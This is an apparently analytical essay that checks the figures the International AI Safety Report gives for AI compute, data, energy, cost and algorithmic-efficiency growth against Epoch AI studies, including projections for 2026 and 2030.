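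This is an easy test, because they chose the rates with GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra already in the data. They also report that a forecaster in 2020 would have found growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x a year for frontier models. Applied to GPT-3, those rates give a range of about 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023. The true value was probably in that range, but the range is too wide to have been much use.

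In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5x a year. They cite Sevilla and Roldán's study, which has "4-5x" in its title, and Epoch AI's web page of current trends, which may be the source of the higher number. The change from 4x in the 2025 edition does not show that growth has sped up, though readers who compare the two editions will probably conclude that it has. The earlier rate comes from notable models up to early 2022 and the later one from the largest models, and most of the difference was already visible in May 2024. Section 1.3 does not explain the change.

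Either edition could have listed the rate as "4x to 5x a year". Readers would have seen that the number is uncertain, and the 2026 figure would not have looked like a jump. The 2025 list marks only one rate, for algorithmic efficiency, as having "higher uncertainty", which suggests that the others are more certain.

### Has growth changed recently?

An error in one model's compute estimate barely affects a 14-year trend but can greatly change a growth rate measured over three years. Epoch AI's estimates imply that compute grew about 4.5x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The true rate would be 2.5x a year if the GPT-4 estimate were five times too high, and 8x if it were five times too low.

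The interim report says there is not enough data to tell whether the trend is changing over a shorter period such as the 2020s. Sevilla and Roldán's interval of 1.5x to 11.8x for the period since February 2022 supports this. Section 1.3 of the January 2025 edition omits the statement, and the chart's caption says that developers have used more compute "at an increasing pace since 2010". The 2022 paper supports the caption if it means that growth has been faster since 2010 than before, but not if it means that growth kept accelerating after 2010. Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI had already tested for continued acceleration by fitting several accelerating curves to the notable models. None was reliably better than steady exponential growth, though they could not rule out acceleration.

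### Checking the energy and chip rates

Apart from compute, the lists of 2024 and 2025 contain two rates for hardware. The energy that powers the chips during training grows 3x a year, and hardware efficiency improves 1.3x a year. Neither comes with a reference in the list. If a company does four times as many operations as last year, and each unit of energy now pays for 1.3 times as many, then

energy growth = 4 / 1.3 ≈ 3.1x a year

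The three rates fit together because the energy rate follows almost entirely from the other two. It therefore adds no independent evidence, and any weakness in the other two rates affects it as well. If compute grew 5.3x a year, for example, energy use would grow 4.1x.

The International AI Safety Report uses "hardware efficiency" to mean at least two things. One is how much computation a dollar buys, which according to the report has grown 1.35x a year since 2010. The other is computation per unit of energy, for which the interim report's section on the environment gives a growth rate of 26% a year. Only the energy measure belongs in the calculation above, but the two rates are close enough that the answer rounds to 3x with either.

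A more serious difficulty is that the 1.3x in the list excludes gains from two changes in chip design and use. The interim report puts the improvement in both measures at roughly 30% a year, "with an additional factor of 10x – 100x" from these changes, but section 1.3 of its successor omits this sentence. Chipmakers added tensor cores, circuits built specially for the multiplications that AI needs, and developers switched to number formats with fewer digits, which chips can process faster. The interim report does not give the period over which these gains came, but a tenfold gain over 14 years adds 18% a year. Total efficiency would then improve about 1.5x a year, and energy use would grow about 2.6x a year instead of 3x. A hundredfold gain would lower that growth to about 2.2x a year, a large difference for a grid planner.

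The International AI Safety Report also calculates the energy used by the largest training runs of 2023, which took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It estimates that such a run would consume about 40 gigawatt-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, at 1,400 watts each including cooling. The report doesn't state the utilisation, but it can be worked out from these figures. At 1,400 watts, 40 gigawatt-hours will run one chip for about 10^11 seconds, so each chip must do almost 5 × 10^14 operations a second. That is nearly half an H100's top speed, which is at the optimistic end. At 40% utilisation, the run would need about 49 gigawatt-hours. The choice of chip is optimistic too, because the 5 × 10^25 matches Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra, and Google trained Gemini on its own chips, not on H100s. The figure is still accurate enough for its purpose, which is to show the order of magnitude.

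If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation each year while the largest users need four times as much, most of the growth in compute must come from companies spending more. The International AI Safety Report correctly draws this conclusion, and Bengio makes the same point with the same two rates.

In the capabilities chapter of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues give no yearly rate for hardware efficiency or for energy per training run. The old energy rate of 3x was paired with 4x growth in compute, so it doesn't fit the 2026 compute rate of 5x. The new rate implies about 3.8x for energy, or less if the estimate includes the gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats.

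### What a training run costs

The interim report claims that large technology companies have enough cash to scale up the latest training runs by 100 to 1,000 times, and it cites the annual report of Alphabet, Google's parent company. An annual report can show how much cash Alphabet has, but checking the claim also requires the cost of a training run, and the interim report's trend sections don't estimate what it costs to train a leading model.

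Epoch AI filled the gap shortly afterwards. *How Much Does It Cost to Train Frontier AI Models?* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of two to three each year for eight years. The January 2025 report cites the study where it explains how developers build models, but not in Section 1.3. That section gives growth rates for compute, data, energy, algorithms and hardware, but none for cost. The omission is strange, since the writers name financial capital as one of the likely limits on further growth.

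Cottier's result is also a check on the list. If compute grows 4x a year and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much of it each year, costs should grow about 3x a year, which is at the top of Cottier's range. If compute grows 5x, costs should grow 3.7x, which is above the range. The likely reason for the mismatch is again that the 1.35x leaves out tensor cores and shorter number formats, and so understates how fast AI computation has become cheaper.

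By 2026 the cost of training is part of the main argument. Bengio and colleagues write that current frontier training runs cost about $500 million in computational resources alone, and that the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. They again cite Epoch AI, for its trends page and a short analysis of what it took to train xAI's model Grok 4. One exceptionally large model is weak evidence for a claim about frontier training runs in general, especially as they also note that OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor. Elsewhere in the chapter they say "hundreds of millions" of dollars, which is safer.

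The International AI Safety Report is also wrong about the reported costs of DeepSeek-V3, the best-known cheap model. In a passage on training methods, it says that the model reportedly cost about $10,000 to fine-tune and that its pre-training costs "were not reported". But DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024 gives about $5.3 million for pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage of training, assuming that a chip costs $2 an hour to rent. The $10,000 is a later line in the same table. The $5.3 million excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, so it does not show that anyone can build such a model for that sum. But it is a rare cost figure from a developer near the frontier, and it is about a hundredth of the $500 million that the Safety Report gives as typical. The Safety Report should have told policymakers about it and explained the difference.

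### What users pay

The price of using a model affects more people than the cost of training one, which matters mainly to the few companies that can afford it. The January 2025 edition gives the only figure for this price in the trend sections of the series. Bengio writes that a million words from GPT-3 cost about $25 in 2022, and that by 2023 Meta's Llama 2 7B, a model of equal performance, produced them for almost $1.

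The International AI Safety Report produced this figure from the price lists of OpenAI and Together, a company that rents out access to other developers' models, rather than taking it from Epoch AI or another research group. It compares models with about the same score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-3 and Llama 2 7B both score about 44%. The caption describes the chart as "primarily for illustrative purposes" because both prices and scores depend on how they are measured. The report adds that OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the newer models in the chart, writes long chains of reasoning that users cannot see, so a dollar probably buys fewer usable words than the chart shows.

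The label is fair, but the text makes a stronger claim. Bengio writes that prices at a given level of capability have fallen by "multiple orders of magnitude", while his example is a fall of 25 times, or about one and a half orders. He partly attributes such falls to better hardware, but at 1.35x a year, a year of hardware progress would have cut $25 only to about $18.50. Model size explains far more of the fall. Llama 2 7B has 7 billion weights, exactly 25 times fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion, and a model with fewer weights needs proportionally less computation for each word. The exact match with the price is partly luck, but the main change was that Meta had matched GPT-3's test score with a much smaller model. Meta also gave the model away, so Together had no training costs to recover.

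The 2026 International AI Safety Report states in section 1.3 that AI systems have become substantially more affordable but gives no figure, although one was available. In March 2025, Epoch AI published a study of prices across several benchmarks and found that the price of a fixed level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task and the level.

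## Summarising disputed estimates of data and algorithmic progress

The reports' lists of growth rates also cover training data and algorithmic efficiency, and researchers know less about both than about compute. OpenAI and Google do not disclose how much text they used to train GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and no company publishes its algorithmic efficiency. The reports rely mainly on one Epoch AI paper for the forecast of a data shortage and another for the rate of algorithmic progress, so readers can compare the papers' findings with the summaries that governments read.

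### How much text there is, and when it runs out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compares the stock of public human-written text with the amount that the largest models train on. The paper was rewritten in June 2024.

In the 2024 version, they start from the size of the web. They estimate that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, that an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and that a token takes up about four bytes:

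250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The paper's own estimate is 510 trillion, which comes from treating each input as a range and simulating many combinations. The 95% interval is 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, and it is this wide mostly because the index could hold anywhere from 100 billion to 1,200 billion pages.

They then adjust for quality and repetition. Much of the web is low-quality text, and they think developers can use only 10% to 40% of it without making their models worse. But developers can train on the same text several times, which multiplies the effective stock by three to five. The two adjustments nearly cancel out and leave an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

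For demand, they fit a trend to about 80 language models and find that training datasets have grown 2.4x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9x to 3.0x. The largest datasets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, so they could grow 40-fold before they reached the effective stock:

ln 40 / ln 2.4 ≈ 4.2 years

This trend gives 2028. Villalobos and colleagues average it with a second projection, in which datasets grow with the square root of training compute, and their median year is also 2028. They expect models to use the full stock sometime between 2026 and 2032, or about a year earlier if developers train smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run.

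The date when the text runs out is much less uncertain than the stock of text. If training datasets grow 2.4x a year, doubling the stock delays exhaustion by less than ten months, and the 16-fold range in the estimate of the web's text shifts the date by only about three years. The growth rate matters more, since at 1.9x a year the text would last until about 2030.

The 2022 version was more alarming. It projected that high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and Wikipedia, would run out before 2026, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. The rewrite dropped this distinction. It cites research showing that carefully filtered web pages can train better models than hand-picked collections, and a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and others on how much models gain from repeated text. The date therefore moved largely because the researchers changed their minds about what text is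 usable.

### From "some believe" to "likely enough"

In the interim report of May 2024, Bengio writes that "some believe" a shortage of high-quality online text could slow scaling by 2030. That sentence has no reference, but the one before it cites Muennighoff's study and the 2022 version of the Epoch AI paper, which projected that high-quality text would run out several years sooner. Besiroglu worked on both the paper and the interim report, and may have known that the old date was obsolete, since the new version came out a few weeks later. If so, the writers improved the text but did not cite a source for the change.

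"Some believe" is also an odd way to describe a calculation. Readers cannot tell whether it refers to a projection with stated assumptions or to a few people's hunches, and they cannot look up the assumptions to dispute them.

In the January 2025 edition, Bengio writes in a heading that there is "likely enough" data for scaling until 2030, but in the paragraph below he says that demand is growing fast enough to exhaust human-written internet text by 2030. Both statements can be true if developers fill the gap with data other than text. Still, a minister who reads only the headings will be reassured, whereas someone who read only "some believe" the year before would have been mildly worried. The forecast in the main study of text had meanwhile become somewhat more optimistic, but it still had the text running out around 2028. Bengio gives neither that year nor the range around it in section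 1.3.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report says that data can keep growing exponentially until around 2030. A technical supplement to the same section estimates that the public internet contains about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and says that models are already close to this limit. That is about a fortieth of the effective stock estimated in Epoch AI's 2024 paper, and Meta had already trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. The supplement probably uses "high-quality" in something like the narrow sense of 2022, but it does not define the term. Elsewhere, the section cites the Epoch AI paper on dataset growth without mentioning the discrepancy between the two estimates of the stock.

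### One trend, several growth rates

Both earlier editions of the International AI Safety Report give 2.5x a year as the headline growth rate of training datasets. In the body text, they put growth at about tenfold every three years, which is only about 2.15x a year. The interim report also gives an example, from two billion tokens for the original transformer in 2017 to over three trillion in 2023, which implies faster growth than either figure.

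| Basis | Growth a year | Growth in six years |
|---|---|---|
| "10x every three years" | 2.15x | 100x |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2024 version | 2.4x | 190x |
| Headline rate | 2.5x | 240x |
| Example, 2017 to 2023 | 3.4x | 1,500x |

The first three rates all lie between 1.9x and 3.0x, so none of them is clearly wrong. At 2.5x a year, tenfold growth takes two and a half years, which someone may have rounded up to three. But over six years, growing 2.5x a year and growing tenfold every three years give results that differ by a factor of 2.4, and a simple calculation could have removed the inconsistency. The example has the same fault as the ten-billion-fold increase in compute, because it compares a translation system that needed little text with some of the largest language models of 2023.

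The 2026 edition keeps the 2.5x and cites the Epoch AI paper for it, although the 2024 version has 2.4x. The difference is trivial. The missing interval matters more, because its low and high ends give very different dates for the shortage.

### What could replace the missing text

The simplest way to ease a data shortage is to train on the same text more than once. In the interim report, Bengio cites Muennighoff's finding that training on the same text four times is worth roughly four times the data, and that further repetition helps less. He adds that training on computer code improved performance on ordinary language about as much as doubling the text would have. At the growth rate in the 2024 paper, four times the data would last about 19 months longer.

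The objection that training data can be repeated was fair against the 2022 version of the paper. But Villalobos and colleagues included repetition in their estimate of the data stock when they rewrote the paper, so using it to dispute their 2028 date now counts it twice. Bengio avoids this double counting in the 2025 edition by leaving repetition out of his discussion of data, though that may not have been his reason.

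The 2025 heading depends more on multimodal data (images, video and sound as well as text). Bengio writes that there is enough of it for training runs with a thousand to ten million times GPT-4's compute, and that such runs need "roughly ten times the data". The second claim is wrong if data grows with the square root of compute, as the usual scaling laws imply. Ten times the data would then be enough for only a hundred times the compute. A thousandfold increase in compute would need about 32 times the data, and a ten-million-fold increase about 3,200 times. The low end of his range is also below the ten-thousandfold growth in compute he projects for 2030.

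Villalobos and colleagues, however, conclude that the web's images and videos would not add enough data to prevent a bottleneck. They estimate that the images are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens and the videos to about 1,350 trillion. Adding both to the text on the indexed web makes the raw stock a little over four times as large. If data use grows 2.4x a year, this postpones the shortage by about a year and a half, to around 2030. "Likely enough" is therefore just about defensible on their numbers, provided that a token of video is as useful for training a language model as a token of text, which Bengio says is difficult to judge.

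Villalobos et al. estimate that using private messages and text from closed social media platforms would delay a shortage of training text by about a year and a half. They doubt that developers could use much of this text, because doing so would seriously violate people's privacy and because several rival companies hold it.

The case for synthetic data, which AI models generate themselves, changed most between the editions. Such data is plentiful. OpenAI's models reportedly produce 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. But in 2024 Bengio warned that synthetic data might improve models less than real data does and might amplify their biases. By January 2025 Bengio could cite Llama 3, which Meta trained partly on synthetic data, and OpenAI's o1, which got better at reasoning largely by learning from its own attempts.

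These successes came mainly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. In medical research, a check may take months or years of experiments. The 2026 edition adds that if nobody can verify the output, errors may build up from one generation of models to the next. Synthetic data therefore makes a shortage much less worrying for a company that wants a model to be better at programming than for one that wants it to be better at history. The 2025 heading could have reflected this by saying that public text will probably run out before 2030 and that other data may replace it in some fields.

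### Inferring efficiency from old test scores

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to estimate because it has no stock to count. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, infer it from how well 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 predict the next token in Wikipedia articles and in the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. Researchers call a model's average prediction error its loss. In simplified form, the formula is

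loss = A / (effective model size)^α + B / (effective data)^β

A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to the data. The effective size of a model is its actual number of weights multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its publication date, and effective data is calculated the same way. If two models have the same number of weights and the same amount of training text, but the newer one makes fewer errors, the formula treats the newer one as if it were larger and trained on more text. The rate of algorithmic progress is how fast these factors grow.

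Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula. They tested each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. As yearly gains, these are

2^(12/8.4) ≈ 2.7x, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x

The paper's abstract rounds the halving time to eight months, which is equivalent to 2.8x a year. Pooling the ten versions that predict best hardly changes the median, but it widens the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, or 256x to 1.6x a year. The 256x figure is implausible, but it shows how weakly the data limit the answer when the formula isn't fixed.

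One reason is that developers usually introduced better algorithms and larger models at the same time, so it is difficult to tell which lowered the loss. The method also cannot separate better algorithms from better training text, and it covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Bengio notes in the interim report that many improvements made after pre-training, such as teaching a model to use software tools, raised a benchmark score more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

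### Three summaries of the same paper

The interim report puts the growth of algorithmic efficiency at 1.5x to 3x a year. According to the body of the report, efficiency improves tenfold every two to five years in image classification, game-playing and language modelling, which is about 1.6x to 3.2x a year. The range therefore shows how much the three fields differ, not how uncertain the rate is for language models, which most concern the report. The central estimate of Ho and colleagues is close to the top of the range, which leaves out the part of their interval between 3x and 6.3x. A reader would reasonably conclude that researchers had ruled out such fast rates.

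In the January 2025 edition, Bengio replaces the range with "3x/year (higher uncertainty)". The number now refers to language models, which is an improvement, but readers can't tell from the label whether the true rate might be 2.5x or 6x. He also compounds a rounding error when he turns 3x a year into a 27-fold gain by the end of 2026. Halving every eight months for three years gives 23-fold, and the interval in the paper gives anything from 6-fold to about 250-fold.

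The executive summary of that edition gives growth rates for compute and data but not for algorithms. Leaving out the least certain rate is understandable, but Bengio writes later that its exact value has important implications for policies that monitor training compute. As methods improve, developers can train more capable models each year without crossing a fixed FLOP threshold. Including the rate with its interval would have been more useful than a cleaner list to the officials most likely to read only the summary.

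The 2026 edition finally gives the paper's interval, rounded to 2x to 6x. In one place it attributes the range to "a 2024 study", which lets readers see that the evidence is thin. Elsewhere it says that efficiency gains have "historically provided" 2x to 6x a year, as if the rate had been 2x in some years and 6x in others. The central estimate of 3x appears only near the end of the section, where the report credits it to "studies" but cites only the one paper.

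The International AI Safety Report also understates the effect of progress at the upper bound of its range. It says that if progress continues at the rate it cites, developers could reach the same capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. That corresponds to progress of 1.8x to 3.2x a year, which is the lower half of the report's own range. At the upper bound of 6x a year, compute requirements would fall by a factor of about 1,300 over four years. A government that used the report's projection to plan for the worst case would therefore underestimate how far those requirements could fall.

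### Newer estimates

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), which Anson Ho wrote with different co-authors, estimates the gain at about sixfold a year, so the compute needed for a given performance halves in less than five months. It combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale of ability, whereas the 2024 estimate is based on how well models predict Wikipedia. Some of the difference between the estimates may arise because benchmark scores also reflect improvements made after pre-training, which the 2024 estimate excludes.

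The new estimate appeared just too late for the 2026 edition. It is at the upper edge of that edition's 2x to 6x range, so the range still looks reasonable. The interim report's range of 1.5x to 3x now looks too low, and the 2025 edition's figure of 3x is half what it should be if the new estimate is right.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025) objects more fundamentally that the gain depends on how much compute a developer uses. The researchers compared modern methods with LSTMs, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before transformers. Together, the innovations they tested cut the compute needed to reach the performance of a transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP by a factor of only about eight. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold, whereas the trend in the 2024 paper implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023.

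These results are compatible because the savings grow with scale, and 10^15 FLOP is about twenty billion times less than OpenAI used for GPT-4. Ho and colleagues had already warned that some methods help only large models, and that they had not observed a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. None of the three editions includes this warning next to its growth rate.

The two papers disagree about how much the transformer contributed. Ho and colleagues estimate that it cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, with an interval of 3 to 46, and that this was around a fifth of all algorithmic progress over nine years, measured on a logarithmic scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the gain at 2023 levels of compute to the change from LSTMs to transformers, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and the amount of training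 text.

If the 72% figure is closer to the truth, progress came in a few jumps, and an annual average is a poor guide to the next four years. Bengio wrote in 2024 that efficiency gains in language modelling showed "no sign of slowing down". Ho and his co-authors tested for a change of pace and found, if anything, slightly faster progress after the transformer appeared, but they said their test was too weak to detect a modest change.

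Dependence on scale also complicates multiplying growth in compute by growth in efficiency. If some methods improve efficiency only in large training runs, part of the efficiency gain results from the growth in compute and would shrink if that growth stopped. Dependence on scale also affects whether small developers could soon match today's largest models at low cost, as some fear. If efficiency improved 3x a year at every scale, a developer could do so after four years with about an eightieth of the compute. Ho and colleagues write that their work gives no compelling evidence that modern methods can make very small models perform like much larger ones.

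## Extending the trends to 2026 and 2030

The interim report uses growth rates to project that, if recent trends continue, some models will be trained with 40 to 100 times as much compute by the end of 2026 as the largest models of 2023, using methods that are 3 to 20 times as efficient. The January 2025 edition changes the compute projection for the end of 2026, now a few weeks away, to roughly 100 times and adds a projection of 10,000 times by 2030.

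### Reproducing the multiples

Neither edition shows the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct by compounding 4x a year over different periods.

| Period | Years | Growth at 4x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 to the end of 2026 | 2.7 | 42x |
| End of 2023 to the end of 2026 | 3 | 64x |
| Release of GPT-4 (March 2023) to the end of 2026 | 3.8 | 194x |
| End of 2023 to the end of 2030 | 7 | 16,384x |

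The interim report's lower figure of 40x fits a period of 2.7 years, starting about when the writers were finishing their draft. The efficiency figures fit the same period, since the report's range for algorithmic progress was 1.5x to 3x a year:

1.5^2.7 ≈ 3.0 and 3^2.7 ≈ 19.4

The upper figure for compute, 100x, is too high for growth of 4x a year over 2.7 years. Reaching it would require either growth of about 5.5x a year or 3.3 years at 4x a year. Readers therefore can't tell whether the range from 40x to 100x reflects uncertainty about the growth rate or about the starting date.

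In the 2025 edition, the 27-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency by the end of 2026 is three years of growth at 3x. Three years of compute growth at 4x would be 64x, so the report's higher figure is either rounded up generously or counted from an earlier date. For 2030, the report seems to round down from 16,384 to 10,000. "By 2030" could also mean the start or the end of the year, which is a fourfold difference at 4x a year.

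The choice of growth rate affects the projections more than rounding does. Epoch AI's estimates for frontier models ranged from 3.3x to 5.3x a year, depending on which models and years it counted. Those rates give total growth of 36x to 149x over three years and about 4,300x to 117,000x over seven. Bengio gave a range for the short projection in 2024 but a single number for the long one in 2025, where a range would have been more useful.

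### Which model is the baseline?

The interim report's summary uses the most compute-intensive models "published in 2023" as its baseline, while the body uses those "currently published", meaning as of May 2024. The largest model was probably the same on both dates: Google's Gemini Ultra, which Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. But moving the starting date by five months with the same model changes the projection by a factor of 1.8.

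The 2025 edition has a larger inconsistency. In the summary, Bengio again compares future models with the largest of 2023, but in section 1.3 he makes the same comparison with GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The two baselines lead to different targets:

| Projection | Baseline | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, end of 2026 | Largest model of 2023 | 2 × 10^27 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP |
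| 2025 summary, end of 2026 | Largest model of 2023 | 5 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 2025 section 1.3, end of 2026 | GPT-4 | 2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 2025 summary, 2030 | Largest model of 2023 | 5 × 10^29 FLOP |
| 2025 section 1.3, 2030 | GPT-4 | 2 × 10^29 FLOP |

GPT-4 is the better baseline for 2030, because the study behind that projection arrives at 2 × 10^29 FLOP, a 10,000-fold increase over GPT-4. The study may also have caused the confusion, because it gives the increase as 10,000-fold over GPT-4 in one passage and roughly 10,000-fold over "current models" in another. It puts the largest training runs of the time at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the increase over those is only 4,000-fold.

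### Four limits on training runs in 2030

The study is Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues. They start from the largest runs of 2024 and extend the trend for six years:

5 × 10^25 × 4^6 ≈ 2 × 10^29 FLOP

They then ask whether a physical limit would prevent a run of that size. For each of four possible limits, they estimate the supply in 2030 and calculate the largest training run it would allow.

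| Limit | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power, at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 500x to 15,000x |
| Power, across many sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 1,000x to 100,000x |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 5,000x to 250,000x |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 3,000x to 10 million x |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 150,000x to 5 million x |

Power is the tightest limit. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which needed about 27 megawatts including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expects chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, expects a switch to shorter number formats to double efficiency again, and expects runs to last three times as long, which spreads the energy over more days. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

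27 megawatts × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 6 gigawatts

That is about 30% of the average power draw of all US data centres in 2024. The researchers think a single site could get 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, so a developer would probably have to spread the run over several sites or train for longer. They calculate that 5 gigawatts would be enough if the run lasted more than 300 days.

For training across many sites, they assume that data-centre capacity in the United States grows 15% a year, from 40 gigawatts to about 90. Other uses take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI, and the best-supplied company might devote 26% of that to one run. That would give the run 8 gigawatts, compared with the 6 that the trend requires. The margin is thin and depends heavily on the growth rate. If capacity grew only 10% a year, the low end of the range they consider achievable, the same calculation would leave less than 3 gigawatts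 for the largest run.

On a logarithmic scale, 2 × 10^29 is the midpoint of the range for power across many sites, so the range, taken literally, implies not much better than even odds that there will be enough power. The case for "likely" depends on the researchers' view that their assumptions are conservative. They count only the power that utilities and independent analysts already forecast, but they estimate that electricity would cost only about 40% as much as the chips, so a determined developer could pay for new gas or solar plants. However, new transmission lines typically take about ten years to complete.

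Chip supply is less of a constraint. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100s or their equivalent, and the researchers' median projection is that one developer could have 100 million available for training, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP. The main uncertainty is how fast manufacturers can expand chip packaging and the supply of high-bandwidth memory.

For data, they assume that developers use 20 tokens of training data for each weight in the model, as a well-known scaling law recommends. If D is the number of tokens, the number of weights is D/20, and the usual formula for training compute becomes

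6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

The 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web would then support a run of about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, less than half of what the trend requires. Continuing the trend would take around 800 trillion tokens, so it depends on images, video or synthetic data. The researchers' central guess is that an image or a second of video equals 22 tokens, but they consider anything from 2 to 290 possible. This is why their range for data covers more than three orders of magnitude.

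Latency is the delay while data passes through a model's layers and between chips. Developers process training data in batches, and each batch has to finish before the next one starts. Beyond a certain size, bigger batches add little, so developers could not train a very large model in a reasonable time however many chips they used. This limit is well above the trend for 2030.

Sevilla and his colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are rough. They chose the inputs partly from evidence and partly from their "own guesses and intuitions", then simulated many combinations. The study also covers only what is technically possible. The chips and other equipment for such a run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and they leave open whether anyone will pay that much.

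### From the study to "likely feasible"

Bengio writes that growth on this scale is "likely feasible, depending on investment and policy decisions". This fairly summarizes the study's conclusion and is more cautious than its introduction, where such runs are "very likely possible". He adds that it is unclear whether the economic returns would justify the expense, and notes in a chart caption that the estimates are uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

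The International AI Safety Report describes the separate limits less carefully. It says the largest training runs of 2030 will need 1 to 5 gigawatts, but in the study that is how much one site could supply, and the run needs 6 gigawatts. A reader would conclude that a single large site will be enough. The report also says chip production could allow training with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute, which is within the study's range but above its median of about 45,000 times.

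Bengio's treatment of latency is harder to reconcile with the rest. He reports estimates that limits on moving and processing data will make training runs 10,000 to 10 million times larger than GPT-4's impossible. The low end is far below the study's limit of 150,000 times, perhaps because he also cites a second source. But 10,000 times is the same increase he calls likely feasible by 2030. If the low estimate is right, training runs that grow as projected would reach the limit by 2030, a conflict he does not discuss.

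He also warns that today's pace of scaling is more likely to become infeasible after the 2020s, because of shortages of data, chips, capital and local energy. The study's estimates are consistent with this. At 4x a year, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 would grow to 3.2 × 10^30 by 2032, which is above the highest estimate for power, near the highest for chips and at the bottom of the range for latency. Supplies would keep growing after 2030, but the study projects annual growth of only 30% to 100% in chip production and 10% to 30% in data-centre power, both far below fourfold growth. The warning is probably the safest forecast in the section. It also implies that the projection cannot be extended further, which matters to anyone planning a power station or a chip factory, since these take years to build and then run for decades.

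In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe the outlook for 2030 more loosely, writing that compute per frontier model could keep growing "at current rates" until around 2030 without running into fundamental limits on chips or energy. But their current rate was now 5x a year, while Epoch AI's 2024 study had tested 4x. Six years at 5x would take the largest runs from 5 × 10^25 to almost 8 × 10^29 FLOP, four times the size that Epoch AI had judged feasible. In a later Epoch AI report, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, David Owen (2025) again concluded that scaling was likely to continue and that developers could overcome the obstacles of data, power and cost.

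### Checking the 2026 projection

The target for the end of 2026 is 2 × 10^27 FLOP if the baseline is GPT-4, and up to 5 × 10^27 if it is the largest model of 2023.

In mid-2025, the projection looked very good. Epoch AI estimated that xAI had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which came out that July. This is 25 times its estimate for GPT-4, the same increase that growth of 4x a year from March 2023 would have produced. For the projection to hold, training compute had to grow another fourfold by the end of 2026.

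There is no good public evidence that it did. No developer appears to have announced a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP, and one disclosure suggests that some leading models were trained with far less compute. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. The article is mainly about whether AI companies could use a model's pre-training loss (its error at predicting text) to decide when to slow down.

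Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the same about compute in a post on X. He later clarified that the figure includes training after pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. So a typical Claude model of 2026 used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4, and at most a twentieth of the lower target.

This does not settle whether the projection failed, because Bengio projected the size of the largest runs and Kaplan described "most" of one company's models, so the exceptions could be the largest. The projection also counts unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, says his charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have not published comparable figures for their latest models.

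The only numbers for Anthropic's largest runs are informal guesses by one forum user, Vladimir Nesov, who had just had to lower his earlier estimates because of Anthropic's statement. In a reply to backslashN, he considers what would follow if Fable 5.0, from the company's larger line of models, had needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 15 times GPT-4's compute. He guesses that Anthropic's next, bigger run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, but the company has delayed it until January 2027. If these figures are right, Anthropic would miss even the lower target, and its next model would still fall short after the deadline.

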